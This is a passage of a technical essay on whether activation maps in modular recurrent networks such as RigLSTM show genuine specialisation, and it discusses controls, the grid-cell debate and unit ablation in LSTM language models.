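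They trained about 20,000 models, with 2 to 32 rules and five network sizes. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each system performed best. The last column leaves out the two systems whose selection was built on the rule, and gives the percentage of comparisons in which the learned-modular system beat the monolithic one.

| Tasks | Ground-truth | Rule-selected | Learned | Monolithic | Learned beats monolithic |
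|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4 | 20.5 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 59.6 |
| Recurrent, classification | 64.8 | 32.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 54.4 |
| Recurrent, regression | 77.6 | 18.4 | 0 | 4.0 | 13.6 |

Dividing the work by rule clearly helped, especially when there were many rules, but training alone rarely produced that division. The learned-modular systems specialised more than they would have with random activation, but much less than the ground-truth systems. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules increased.

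The recurrent results are the most relevant to networks like RigLSTM. When the task was to predict a number, the monolithic network beat the learned-modular one in 86% of comparisons, and in 94% on longer sequences with more widely spread inputs. Separate modules therefore do not guarantee specialisation or better performance, even on data made of separate rules.

Mittal and colleagues used weighted averages throughout. They left for future work systems that select some modules and ignore the rest, so RigLSTM's top-k selection might do better or worse. They also used generic training settings for all systems, so careful tuning could change some of the comparisons.

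### Why digit images have no such score

One could apply the same formulas to digits by treating "stroke" and "background" as two rules, but the result would mean much less. In the synthetic tasks, the rule is independent of the input, so a module can't score well by responding to the size of the input numbers. In binary digits, however, the label is the input. With five of six cells active and their states fixed at random, as in the previous section, one can usually identify the label from which cell is inactive, so an untrained network would usually get the best possible score.

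The rules also define what the network has to compute. Adding two numbers with one set of weights is a different calculation from adding them with another, so giving each to its own module is a sensible solution. Nobody knows whether naming a digit divides into calculations for stroke and background, for different stroke directions, for different parts of the image, or not at all. A researcher who tries all these labels after looking at the maps, and reports the one with the highest score, will tend to find specialisation whether or not it is there.

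Mittal and colleagues discuss this difficulty for real data, where a network trained on photographs could specialise by dataset, by living and non-living things, or by details such as eyes and wheels. They suggest choosing a plausible division, building it into a network, and seeing whether performance improves. For digits, this would mean forcing one cell to update only on strokes and another only on background. If this network were no more accurate than one with learned selection, there would be little reason to think the task needs this division.

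### Recent scores for data without rules

Most of the metrics from 2025 and 2026 come from mixture-of-experts language models, which also have no known rules, so researchers use topics or groups of similar words as labels. *Elastic MoE* (2025), for example, measures the mutual information between the choice of expert and three domains: mathematics, common sense and computer code. A new training method raised this from 0.047 to 0.060 (27.5%), and a further addition raised the value to 0.063. The paper interprets higher values as a sign that experts take on distinct functional roles. But assuming the three domains are equally common, even 0.063 is only 4% of the information in the label if the unit is bits, or 6% if it is nats.

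A rarely used expert can look specialised by chance, because a few tokens seldom have the same mix of topics as the whole text. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore compares each expert's tokens with the average for its layer, and calculates the difference expected if the expert had received the same number of tokens at random. It also scores each expert twice, once on the tokens the expert receives and once on the words its output makes more likely. An activation map of a digit network provides only the first kind of evidence. The second would require measuring how each cell's updates change the scores of the ten digits.

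Other metrics are easier to misread. *What Gets Activated* (2026) uses the entropy of the choice between one expert and all the others, within each domain. This entropy is equally low whether the model almost always or almost never chooses the expert, so it has to be read alongside the activation rate. *DBES* (2026) includes a score for how often the same expert handles several consecutive tokens. On an image of a digit, a cell that only followed pixel values would score high, because most neighbouring pixels in a row are the same.

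Rossigneux and Haroun combine the mutual information between class and module with the effective number of modules in use, which detects collapse. A common formula for this number is the exponential of the entropy of the usage shares. In the idealised digit network with five of six cells active, four cells make 20% of the updates each, cell-0 makes 16% and cell-4 makes 4%. The effective number is then about 5.5 out of 6, close to perfectly even use, although four of the cells have plain white maps.

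*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) applies one modularity formula to a network's recurrent weights to measure structural modularity, and to the correlations between neurons' activities to measure what the paper calls functional modularity. Another score compares how strongly two groups of neurons correlate with two outputs. Béna and Goodman have three measures of their own for small networks with separately wired groups. Correlations can be misleading in a digit network, because many neurons' activities may rise and fall together only because the neurons receive the same pixel.

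One way to deal with such a shared cause is to hold the input fixed. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) does this when comparing the neurons selected for different domains of text. In the model OLMoE, the overlap between domains was 24% when counting all tokens, but 48% when counting only types of token that occurred in every group of texts. Vocabulary therefore explained much of the apparent difference between domains, but not all of it, since the same tokens still selected partly different neurons in different domains.

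In binary images of digits, a pixel's value determines whether it is stroke or background, so the researcher needs a label that can vary while the pixel stays the same. For example, the label could be whether a stroke has already appeared in the current row. The researcher would then compute the mutual information between this label and the cell's state, using only background pixels. A cell that only follows pixel values would score exactly zero. A score clearly above chance would show that the cell's activity also depends on earlier pixels or on the position in the row, and comparing pixels in the same column would separate the two.

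## What else could produce a convincing map?

A digit-shaped map can result from the pixel values and the rule for selecting cells, even if the cells have not learned to specialise. Other possible causes include the position of a pixel in the sequence, the choice of images, a lucky training run and the stage at which the researcher looks. The researcher can test for each cause by changing only that factor and making the map again.

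### Position in the sequence

Goyal et al. and Wang et al. both used a fixed scan order, so the blank rows above a digit always come first. A cell active in those rows may be responding to the start of the sequence rather than to the background.

The initial state also affects which cell the selection rule leaves inactive. Many recurrent networks begin with a state of all zeros. If RigLSTM does so, every inner product at the first step is zero, and all the cells tie with a score of zero. An arbitrary detail, such as the order in which the code lists the cells, then determines which one stays inactive. That cell's state and score remain zero until an active cell's score turns negative, which may happen at once or only after many steps. A black area at the top of a map could therefore result from the cell's place in the list.

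Position can also inflate a selectivity score. MNIST digits fit into roughly the central 17 by 17 pixels of a 24-by-24 image. Suppose a cell ignores the pixel values and is active only inside that square. If strokes cover a fifth of the image, the cell is active on all of the strokes and 38% of the background, which gives a selectivity index of 0.45. A reader could recognise the problem from the cell's map, which would be a plain white square, but not from the score alone.

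A simple check is to average a cell's activity at each position over many images. This average is the best guess of its activity from position alone, so any departure from it in a single map must depend on the image. The check is strict because digits are centred, so even a true stroke cell would have a high average in the middle.

Changing the images gives a clearer answer. The table lists what three kinds of cell should do.

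| Change | Cell that follows pixel values | Cell that follows the step number | Cell that keeps track of strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add five blank rows at the top | Pattern moves down with the digit | Pattern stays at the same steps | Pattern moves down with the digit |
| Swap rows and columns | Pattern turns with the digit | Pattern stays at the same steps | Pattern turns with the digit, perhaps with errors |
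| Shuffle the pixels | Digit reappears when the shuffle is undone | Pattern stays at the same steps | Pattern breaks up |

Rows can be added because a recurrent network accepts sequences of any length. Swapping rows and columns turns upright strokes, which arrive as short pulses one row apart, into long unbroken runs. A cell that had learned to follow strokes in only one of these forms would make mistakes.

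Shuffling is the only one of these changes that clearly distinguishes a cell that follows pixel values from one that tracks strokes. The result is easier to interpret if the map still shows the digit, because a shuffled sequence contains no strokes for the cell to detect. If the map no longer shows the digit, the cell may depend on strokes, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted the whole network.

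Wang and colleagues changed the image size in their experiment, which rules out one explanation based on position. Their network trained on rows of 14 pixels. If a cell had learned to count columns, its pattern would repeat every 14 steps and make slanted stripes on an image 24 pixels wide. Cell-4 followed the strokes instead, but this doesn't explain why the cell was inactive at the top of the image, where position and background still coincide.

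### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

The best-known precedent for this kind of control comes from research on saliency maps, pictures meant to show which pixels an image classifier relies on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and remade the maps. They also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. Some methods produced nearly the same maps in these conditions, so those maps were weak evidence of what the network had learned.

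The first test would be easy to run on RigLSTM. An untrained copy has the same selection rule and receives the same pixels, and the calculation with random fixed states suggests that it could also produce a stroke map and a background map. The comparison is fair only if the researcher chooses which cells to display in the same way for both networks. For example, a researcher who picks the two most opposite maps from the trained network should do the same for the untrained one.

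Results from shuffled labels are harder to interpret. Shuffling leaves the images unchanged but removes any connection between a digit's shape and its name, so the network can only memorise. If a stroke cell still appeared, it would not be the result of learning what digits look like, but it could still be useful, because the network must tell the images apart by their strokes to memorise each one's label.

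A task that doesn't involve the strokes would avoid this problem. For example, the researcher could set one corner pixel at random and train the network to report its value at the end. If a clear stroke map also appeared in that network, the need to recognise digits could not be the reason for it.

### Patterns that hold in only one dataset

MNIST contains only one kind of image. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading a single dataset can be. The language model BERT turns each sentence into 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its last layer. For a given neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues found the ten sentences in a dataset that gave it the highest values, and looked for something the sentences had in common.

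The top sentences for neuron 221 differed across three datasets, even though the network was the same. Those from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each list suggests a clear function for the neuron, but the three functions have little in common.

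To find out how common this was, two people examined each list of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the top sentences or a random selection. The table shows how often both found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

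A random direction is an arbitrary weighted sum of all 768 neurons, so there is no reason to expect the network to use it as a unit. But its top sentences looked as meaningful as those of real neurons. The low figure for random selections confirms that the patterns were in the sentences, but they were not evidence that a neuron had a particular job. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets.

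"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space. The sentences in a dataset with the highest values along any direction therefore tend to lie close together and resemble one another.

Some patterns held across datasets. In a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's value for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce.

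*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a collection of many kinds of text as a partial safeguard, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of it. The paper acknowledges that it covers only the neurons' highest values, so their behaviour at lower values remains unknown.

In MNIST, stroke pixels have the value 1, belong to the minority and lie near the middle of the image, so these properties nearly coincide. Inverting the image separates pixel value from the other two, because the strokes become 0s and the background becomes 1s. A cell that is active whenever the pixel is 1 would then trace the background. A second test could use a solid white square, which contains many 1s but no strokes. A cell that tracks the edges or width of strokes should behave differently inside the square.

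### A second training run

Cells are numbered arbitrarily, so a researcher who retrains the network from a new random start has to match cells between the two networks before comparing their maps.

There are 720 ways to pair the cells of two six-cell networks one to one. For each pairing, one can average the correlations between the paired cells' maps on the same images, then keep the pairing with the highest average. The best of 720 pairings will show fairly good agreement by chance, so it is safer to choose the pairing on half of the test images and measure agreement on the other half. Repeating the procedure with untrained networks would show how much agreement comes from the architecture.

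If runs disagreed, the cells could still have specialised functions, because each network may divide the work differently. But the disagreement would be evidence against the claim that digit recognition naturally divides into strokes and background, because some networks would have recognised digits without that division.

### Roles that change as the network runs

A cell's weights stay the same from the first pixel of an image to the last, but its state and the states it receives from other cells change. What the cell does may therefore change too, even though a single map for the whole image suggests that it does the same thing throughout.

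In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers that apply the same filters several times in a row. A filter is a small set of weights that responds to a pattern wherever it occurs in the image. In an ordinary deep network, each layer has its own filters, and researchers widely believe that early layers detect edges and textures while later ones detect complex objects. A network that reuses its filters cannot divide these tasks between layers.

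Schwarzschild and colleagues constructed images that maximised a filter's response at a given pass, to see what it responded to. The same filters responded to edges and textures in early passes and to more abstract features later. The filters had not changed, but from the second pass onwards their input was the result of the previous pass. A name based on the early images would therefore be wrong for the later passes.

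Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether each filter works mainly in a single pass by counting how often it responded to 1,000 small photographs after each pass. Many filters were at least 20% as active in their least active pass as in their most active one. They made the same plot for an untrained network and concluded that the pattern in the trained networks did not simply result from the design. The change from simple to complex features is less certain because it rests on judging the constructed images by eye.

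In the digit network, cell-4 could follow strokes in the top rows and do something else once the network can predict the digit fairly well. An average over the whole image would hide this change. Computing the cell's response separately for the top, middle and bottom of the image would reveal it, but the responses could also differ because digits contain different strokes in those places. Placing the same short stroke at several heights in an otherwise blank image would avoid this problem.

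### Roles that change during training

In the bouncing-ball test by Goyal and colleagues, the active strips matched the balls early in training but less so later, so a map from a single stage of training can mislead. A fixed mask hid everything outside each cell's own strip of the frame, so the network could learn only when to activate each cell, not which part of the frame it covered.

With four of the six cells active, a random choice would cover any given ball's strip two times out of three. Goyal and colleagues report that the early match was strong but give no figures, so it is hard to say how far the match exceeded this baseline or how much of it remained at the end.

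A researcher who looked only at the early network would conclude that the cells follow the balls, while one who looked only at the later network, which predicted the balls' motion better, might see little specialisation. Both could be describing their maps accurately, but it would be a mistake to treat either map as a description of how the fully trained network works, or how this type of network works in general.

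The weaker match also has more than one explanation. If predictable motion needs less attention, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, a cell may remain specialised for its strip but need fewer updates. However, while a ball moves through an inactive cell's strip, other cells must supply the changing part of the prediction, perhaps after reading what the inactive cell has stored. Cells assigned to other parts of the image may therefore have taken over some of the prediction for that strip.

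Wang and colleagues show maps from only one stage of training. Saving the network at regular intervals would help to show whether the division between units lasts. The researcher could then plot the match between maps and image alongside the error on the task. For the digit network, this would show whether the stroke map becomes clearer as accuracy improves, is there from the start, or fades before training ends.

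Striking maps can also appear late in training. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) followed 100 units in a network as it learned to navigate. Early in training, all of them had maps like those of units that respond to the walls of the arena. Some kept these maps, while others changed a great deal and developed regular grids. These grids became part of a long dispute about what a map can prove.

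### The dispute over grid cells

In 2005, neuroscientists reported neurons in the rat brain that are each active at many places in a room, with those places forming a regular hexagonal pattern. These grid cells appear to help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. If a recurrent network trained on path integration developed the same pattern, that could help explain why the brain has it.

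To make the maps in this research, researchers run the network on long simulated walks and average each unit's activity at every location. A grid score then measures how well each map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees. This is more thorough than showing activity on three images, and many researchers report scores for all units.

Cueva and Wei gave their network the speed and direction of a simulated animal and trained it to output the animal's coordinates. They found grid-like maps, bands, borders and irregular patches, and printed the maps of every unit. They acknowledged that, unlike the brain's grids, theirs were rectangular in a square arena and had fewer repetitions. Grids appeared only when the training included both noise and a penalty on activity. Cueva and Wei concluded that such patterns may be a natural way to represent space efficiently.

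Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a larger navigation system the same year. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reports concerns that these units are no more grid-like than low-pass filtered noise. Such noise is random speckle blurred until only broad patches remain. Some of these patches will happen to be evenly spaced and get a high grid score, although no network produced them.

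Grid-like maps also appear outside navigation. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found them in networks without recurrence that performed non-spatial tasks. They took this as support for the idea that grids are an effective code. The finding also means that a grid-like map is weak evidence that a unit helps with navigation.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues give the most positive account in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They report that recurrent networks trained on path integration develop hexagonal grids if their activity can't be negative, and offer a mathematical theory of why.

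*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested how general such results were by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs. A network counted as successful if its position error was under 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide. The standard for grids was generous, since one unit with a high enough score was sufficient. Most networks learned the task, but few developed grids, even though the search concentrated on settings that had produced them before.

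The deciding factor was what the networks had to output. Instead of coordinates, many had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that are each active around a particular location. The researcher chooses the shape of that activity. It can be a simple bump, or a bump surrounded by a ring of negative values:

$$p(x) = a_E\, e^{-|x|^2/2\sigma_E^2} - a_I\, e^{-|x|^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

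Here $x$ is the distance from the preferred location, $a_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the height and width of the bump, and $a_I$ and $\sigma_I$ are those of the wider bump subtracted from it. A set of such targets can be broken down into waves across the arena. In two dimensions, the strength of waves with frequency $k$ is proportional to

$$\left(a_E\sigma_E^2\, e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - a_I\sigma_I^2\, e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}\right)^2$$

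The table gives the result for a bump of width 1 and a subtracted bump of width 2. A frequency of zero means the activity is uniform.

| Target | $a_E$ | $a_I$ | Strength at frequency 0 | Strongest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bump | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference of bumps with equal height | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Difference of bumps with equal volume | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.96 |

Only the last target favours a repeating pattern. Its waves are about 6.5 bump widths apart, so a wider bump produces a coarser grid. In the experiments, the width the researchers chose also determined the grid spacing. The targets therefore largely determined the grids' regularity and spacing before training began.

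Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the grids depended on a detail missing from several earlier papers. The papers described the difference between two bumps of equal height, but the code used a formula that gives both bumps the same total. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the published description, no grids appeared.

Even suitable targets were not always enough. In one search of 1,086 runs close to the most promising settings, only one run scored better than networks trained with the formula from the code. Two more runs with the same settings but different random starts scored poorly. When the simulated place cells had varied sizes and several preferred locations, as real ones do, the networks tracked position just as accurately but developed no grids.

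Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids in networks that output coordinates, but Cueva and Wei did. The difference may be due to Cueva and Wei's penalty on activity, which Schaeffer and colleagues don't list among their search settings. The share of networks with grids also depends on which designs the search includes, so it doesn't measure how likely a sensible design is to produce grids.

The two groups continued to disagree. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues used previously published theory to re-examine the analysis and simulations behind the claim that grids are fragile. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) maintained that networks trained on path integration almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by other means.

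Dorrell and Whittington take a position between the two. They don't think the need for particular settings rules out the theory, because the brain could use those settings. They think it is a bigger problem that real place cells lack the ring of negative values the theory needs. Still, they conclude that networks robustly develop grids when training combines path integration, a good code for position and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. They say the exact requirements remain unclear.

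Their review also separates the effects of the targets from those of the task. Models that only have to encode the ring-shaped targets, without path integration, still develop hexagonal maps. But their grids fall into two groups, rotated 30 degrees relative to each other, which experimenters do not see in the brain. Adding path integration aligns the grids. This alignment is therefore better evidence of the task's influence than the more striking hexagons.

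One could test the digit network in a similar way by varying the number of cells, the number active at each step and the way the network encodes a pixel, then counting how many of the versions with similar accuracy have a stroke cell. If the cell appeared under some selection rules but not others while accuracy stayed the same, the rule would explain the map better than the task would.

Even when grid cells appear reliably, they may not perform the function their maps suggest. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard recurrent networks in which units with band-like maps seemed to carry out path integration. The networks could still track their position without the grid cells.

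## Does removing a unit damage only the function its map suggests?

Ablation means changing part of a network to see how its performance changes, for example by removing the grid cells from a network that tracks its position. An activation map shows how the input affects a unit, while ablation shows how the unit affects the output. The neuron in the first section has a perfect stroke map but no outgoing weights, so removing it would not change any answers.

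If cell-4 handles strokes and cell-0 handles the background, removing either cell should damage only that cell's function. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. A drop in overall accuracy would only show that the network uses the cell for something.

### Ways to remove a unit

Removing a neuron from a recurrent network means replacing its value, because the network's computation uses a value from every neuron at every step. The choice of replacement can change the result.

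| Method | What happens to the unit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Its state is 0 at every step | Zero may be unusual, or may carry a meaning |
| Mean | Each neuron keeps its average value over many inputs | The unit may never be in this state normally |
| Freezing | Its state stops changing at a chosen step | Anything it stored earlier still reaches other units |
| Swapping | It receives the state it had at the same step for another input | The other units' states may not fit with it |

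If a neuron is always near 0.9 or −0.9 and averages about 0, then zeroing it or setting it to its mean gives the rest of the network a value it never normally receives. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) warn in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that setting a neuron to a very unlikely value can itself cause drastic damage. In image classifiers, they found that setting neurons to their mean did significantly more damage than zeroing them. This may be because neurons in those networks output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers often received zeros during training. LSTM neurons don't do this, so the result may not apply to them.

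In RigLSTM, zeroing also interferes with the choice of cells, because a zeroed cell has a relevance score of zero whatever the pixel.

Excluding cell-4 from the competition causes a different problem. If the network normally updates five of its six cells at each pixel, the remaining five are now all updated every time. Cell-0 then updates on strokes as well, and its map turns white. Any damage could come from the loss of cell-4 or from the change in cell-0. To avoid this, the researcher can record which cells were active in a run of the intact network and impose the same pattern on the damaged network.

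Freezing a cell is the mildest method here because RigLSTM already freezes its inactive cells. Freezing cell-4 from the first pixel prevents it from storing anything about the image, while freezing it from step 300 tests what its later updates add.

Swapping a cell's state between runs gives the most specific result. The researcher could run the network on a 7 and a 1, then copy cell-4's state from the first run into the second. General disruption might produce any wrong answer, but if the answer tends to change to 7, the cell must carry information that the network uses to identify the digit. The stimulation experiment by Salzman and colleagues also had an effect in a predictable direction, which gave it the same strength.

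### What RigLSTM loses without each component

Wang and colleagues ablated components of the design, such as the rule for choosing cells, rather than individual units. They trained all their networks on digits of 14 by 14 pixels and tested them on larger ones. The table shows the percentage of digits that each design identified correctly. Guessing would give about 10%.

| Network | 16 by 16 | 19 by 19 | 24 by 24 |
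|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Grid LSTM (several cells, all updated) | 88.3 | 38.1 | 20.8 |
| RIMs, four of six cells active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| BRIMs (a successor to RIMs) | 88.6 | 74.2 | 51.4 |
| RigLSTM, five of six cells active | 89.5 | 80.7 | 59.6 |

RigLSTM performs clearly better on the larger images. The LSTM and RIMs results are identical to those in Goyal and colleagues' earlier paper, so they were probably taken from it rather than from new runs, and differences in training could explain part of the gap.

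Grid LSTM is divided into cells but does no better than an ordinary LSTM at 24 by 24, so dividing a network into cells isn't enough to produce the improvement. Leaving one cell inactive at each pixel isn't enough either. When Goyal and colleagues activated five of the six cells in RIMs, accuracy at this size was 22.1%, averaged over three runs, compared with 30.9% when all six were active.

Wang and colleagues then changed one component of RigLSTM at a time:

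| Version of RigLSTM | 16 by 16 | 19 by 19 | 24 by 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 89.5 | 80.7 | 59.6 |
| All cells active | 91.1 | 77.1 | 54.0 |
| Active cells chosen at random | 84.1 | 73.3 | 50.4 |
| No transformation of the input into views | 86.3 | 55.3 | 35.8 |
| Each cell receives all views | 85.5 | 71.4 | 50.6 |
| Each cell receives randomly chosen views | 83.5 | 70.3 | 48.8 |
| Each cell reads all other cells | 84.7 | 71.2 | 49.7 |
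| Each cell reads randomly chosen other cells | 85.2 | 73.6 | 48.4 |
| No soft state update | 90.3 | 75.9 | 54.4 |

The version that chooses cells at random is the most relevant to the maps. Its cells switch on and off regardless of the pixels, so no cell can have a map shaped like the digit. It still classified 50.4% of the largest digits correctly. At that size, the full model is 37.7 percentage points more accurate than the LSTM. The random version keeps about three quarters of that lead, and more than half of the full model's lead over RIMs.

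The version with all cells active would have six plain white maps. It scored 54.0%, which keeps 85% of RigLSTM's lead over the LSTM. Choosing cells by their match with the pixel therefore accounts for roughly 6 to 9 points, depending on the comparison, and most of RigLSTM's advantage must come from something else.

The selection rule may still help as its designers intended. Compared with updating every cell, it scores 1.6 points lower at 16 by 16, but 3.6 higher at 19 by 19 and 5.6 higher at 24 by 24. One would expect this trend if inactive cells helped the network keep information through longer runs of similar pixels. At the smallest size, two of the simplified versions beat the full model, although Wang and colleagues write that removing or changing any component makes performance worse.

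Differences of this size may also be unreliable. By the paper's description, each active cell in the full model reads all five others, so versions that read all of them, or five chosen at random, should be the same as the full model. Yet these two versions scored 49.7% and 48.4%, about ten points lower than the full model. Either the description of the setting is wrong, or training the same network twice can change its accuracy by ten points. If the second explanation is right, the nine points lost through random cell choice could also be chance.

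Removing the input transformation did the most damage, but it probably also changed how the cells are ranked. Without the transformation, the pixel vector has 600 numbers and a cell's state has 100, so the inner product used to rank the cells is undefined. Wang and colleagues don't explain what replaced it.

None of these tests removes cell-4 or cell-0. They compare different designs, and each version appears to be a newly trained network, whose cells could have divided the work differently from the start. Even if random choice made performance much worse, that would show that the rule is useful, not that one cell handles strokes and another the background.

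### Masking one cell at a time

Goyal and colleagues removed individual cells from RIMs, though not in the network that classified digits. They used videos of one or two MNIST digits bouncing around inside a 64-by-64 frame. The network received five real frames and then generated the next 25 by itself. The researchers masked out one cell at a time and looked at the resulting videos.

They hoped that masking one cell would have little effect on the rest of the network, but the effect depended on how many cells were active. They reported no problem with two of four or two of five cells active. With three of four, three of five or four of five active, they found that the cells had adapted to one another, so masking one disturbed the others. They also masked parts of LSTMs and several other designs, none of which then did "anything meaningful".

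The evidence is a set of example videos with no measure of error, so the size of the difference is unknown. The lowest share of active cells that caused trouble was 60%. The digit version of RigLSTM updates 83% of its cells at each step, and its cells read from one another more directly, so they might depend on each other at least as much.

Even the good cases would be only partial evidence of specialisation, because a network that continues normally without a cell may not need that cell at all. Masking would show that the cells had different functions only if removing one caused a particular error, such as losing one of the two digits while the other kept moving correctly.

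### Neurons that carry grammatical number

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) comes much closer to this standard. It examines how an LSTM language model matches a verb to its subject. To predict "greets" in "the boy near the cars greets", the network has to retain the singular number of "boy" despite the plural "cars" in between. The network had 1,300 neurons in two layers and was trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text.

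The researchers wrote sentence patterns of increasing difficulty and generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each of the 1,300 neurons to zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests.

Two neurons stood out, and their effects were specific:

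| Sentence type | Intact network | Without the "singular" neuron | Without the "plural" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | 54.2% | Loss under 10% |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | Loss under 10% | 48.0% |

Removing either neuron reduced the network's accuracy to near chance (50%) on one type of sentence and left its accuracy on the other mostly intact. Removing any other neuron did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences, where the two nouns differ in number.

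Lakretz and colleagues point out that plural verb forms such as "greet" are more common in English than singular ones, because they also serve as the infinitive and go with "I" and "you". A network that had lost all information about the subject might therefore default to the plural and appear to have an intact mechanism for plural subjects. This could explain why the network still handled plural sentences after losing the singular neuron, but not why it failed on them after losing the plural one.

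The measured damage also depended on the test sentences. On a mixed collection of natural sentences, removing the plural neuron reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular neuron had no comparable effect. Testing on this collection alone would not have shown the singular neuron's role.

The plots came after the ablations and helped explain them. In sentences with a singular subject, the singular neuron opened its input gate at the subject, then mostly closed it and kept the stored value until the verb. The plural neuron did the same for plural subjects. Another neuron was active from the subject to the verb, even when a second verb came in between. It had unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number neurons and unusually negative connections to their input gates, so its activity pushes them to keep their stored values and block input from new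 nouns.

Removing either number neuron had little effect on short, easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues found ten other neurons that tracked only the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten impaired the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random neurons did in 1,000 trials. The network thus had two ways to track number, and only the harder sentences depended on the pair of specialised neurons.

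### Grammatical gender in eight networks

Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, extended the method to French, where an adjective or past participle must match the gender of its noun. In "la robe avec le sac est bleue" (the dress with the bag is blue), the ending of "bleue" depends on the feminine "robe", not the nearer, masculine "sac". They trained eight LSTMs of the same size from different random starts, removed each neuron in turn, and varied the number of words between the noun and its adjective.

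Each network had between one and five neurons whose removal significantly disrupted agreement, in some constructions by more than 40%. The same neurons mattered for adjectives and participles, which is good evidence that they encode gender in general rather than only in one type of phrase.

The networks varied in how they divided up the work. One had a neuron that mattered for gender only in plural nouns and another that mattered for both singular and plural nouns. Some had separate neurons for singular and plural nouns, and others had a single critical neuron. A finding about one network would have been misleading about how many gender neurons to expect or how they divide the task.

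Removing gender neurons damaged agreement with feminine nouns much more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the network uses the masculine as a default unless something indicates the feminine. If so, agreement with masculine nouns would still be correct without the gender neuron, even if the network remembered nothing about them.

A digit network could also have a default answer. If a damaged network answered "1" for nearly everything, it would appear to have preserved its ability to recognise 1s. Reporting its wrong answers as well as its accuracy for each digit would reveal this.

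### Selective neurons that hardly matter

The number and gender neurons are impressive partly because researchers found them by testing every neuron. Starting with a neuron's selectivity is less reliable. Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron preferred one class of image, using an index of the same form as the one for strokes and background. They then removed each neuron and measured how much the error increased.

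In a network trained on MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the units removed were whole filters, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

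Selectivity might still be useful during training, even if a finished network can lose any one selective neuron. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablation can't settle this, because it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. They changed the training objective instead:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

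Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the network's average selectivity index. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective units and a negative $\alpha$ penalises them.

Penalising selectivity in a network trained on a set of small photographs reduced the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a second network, the penalty could reduce selectivity almost to zero while lowering accuracy by about 2%. Even a small reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and the strongest reward lowered it to about 25% in the first network. Each setting was run 20 times. Selectivity also decreased in combinations of units, so the networks had not merely moved it there from single units.

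These results come from image classifiers without recurrence and concern selectivity for classes such as "cat", whereas a stroke is a simple feature. Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study in which Ukita found that removing units selective for the orientation of edges did more damage than removing less selective ones. A stroke is more like an edge than a cat, so a stroke cell could well be important, but its selectivity doesn't show that it is.

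A neuron can be easy to interpret without being clearly important to a recurrent network's performance. A well-known example comes from an LSTM trained to predict text, in which Radford and colleagues described a neuron that tracks sentiment in 2017. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Donnelly and Roegiest later removed this neuron and found only equivocal effects on performance.

### Removing weights instead of units

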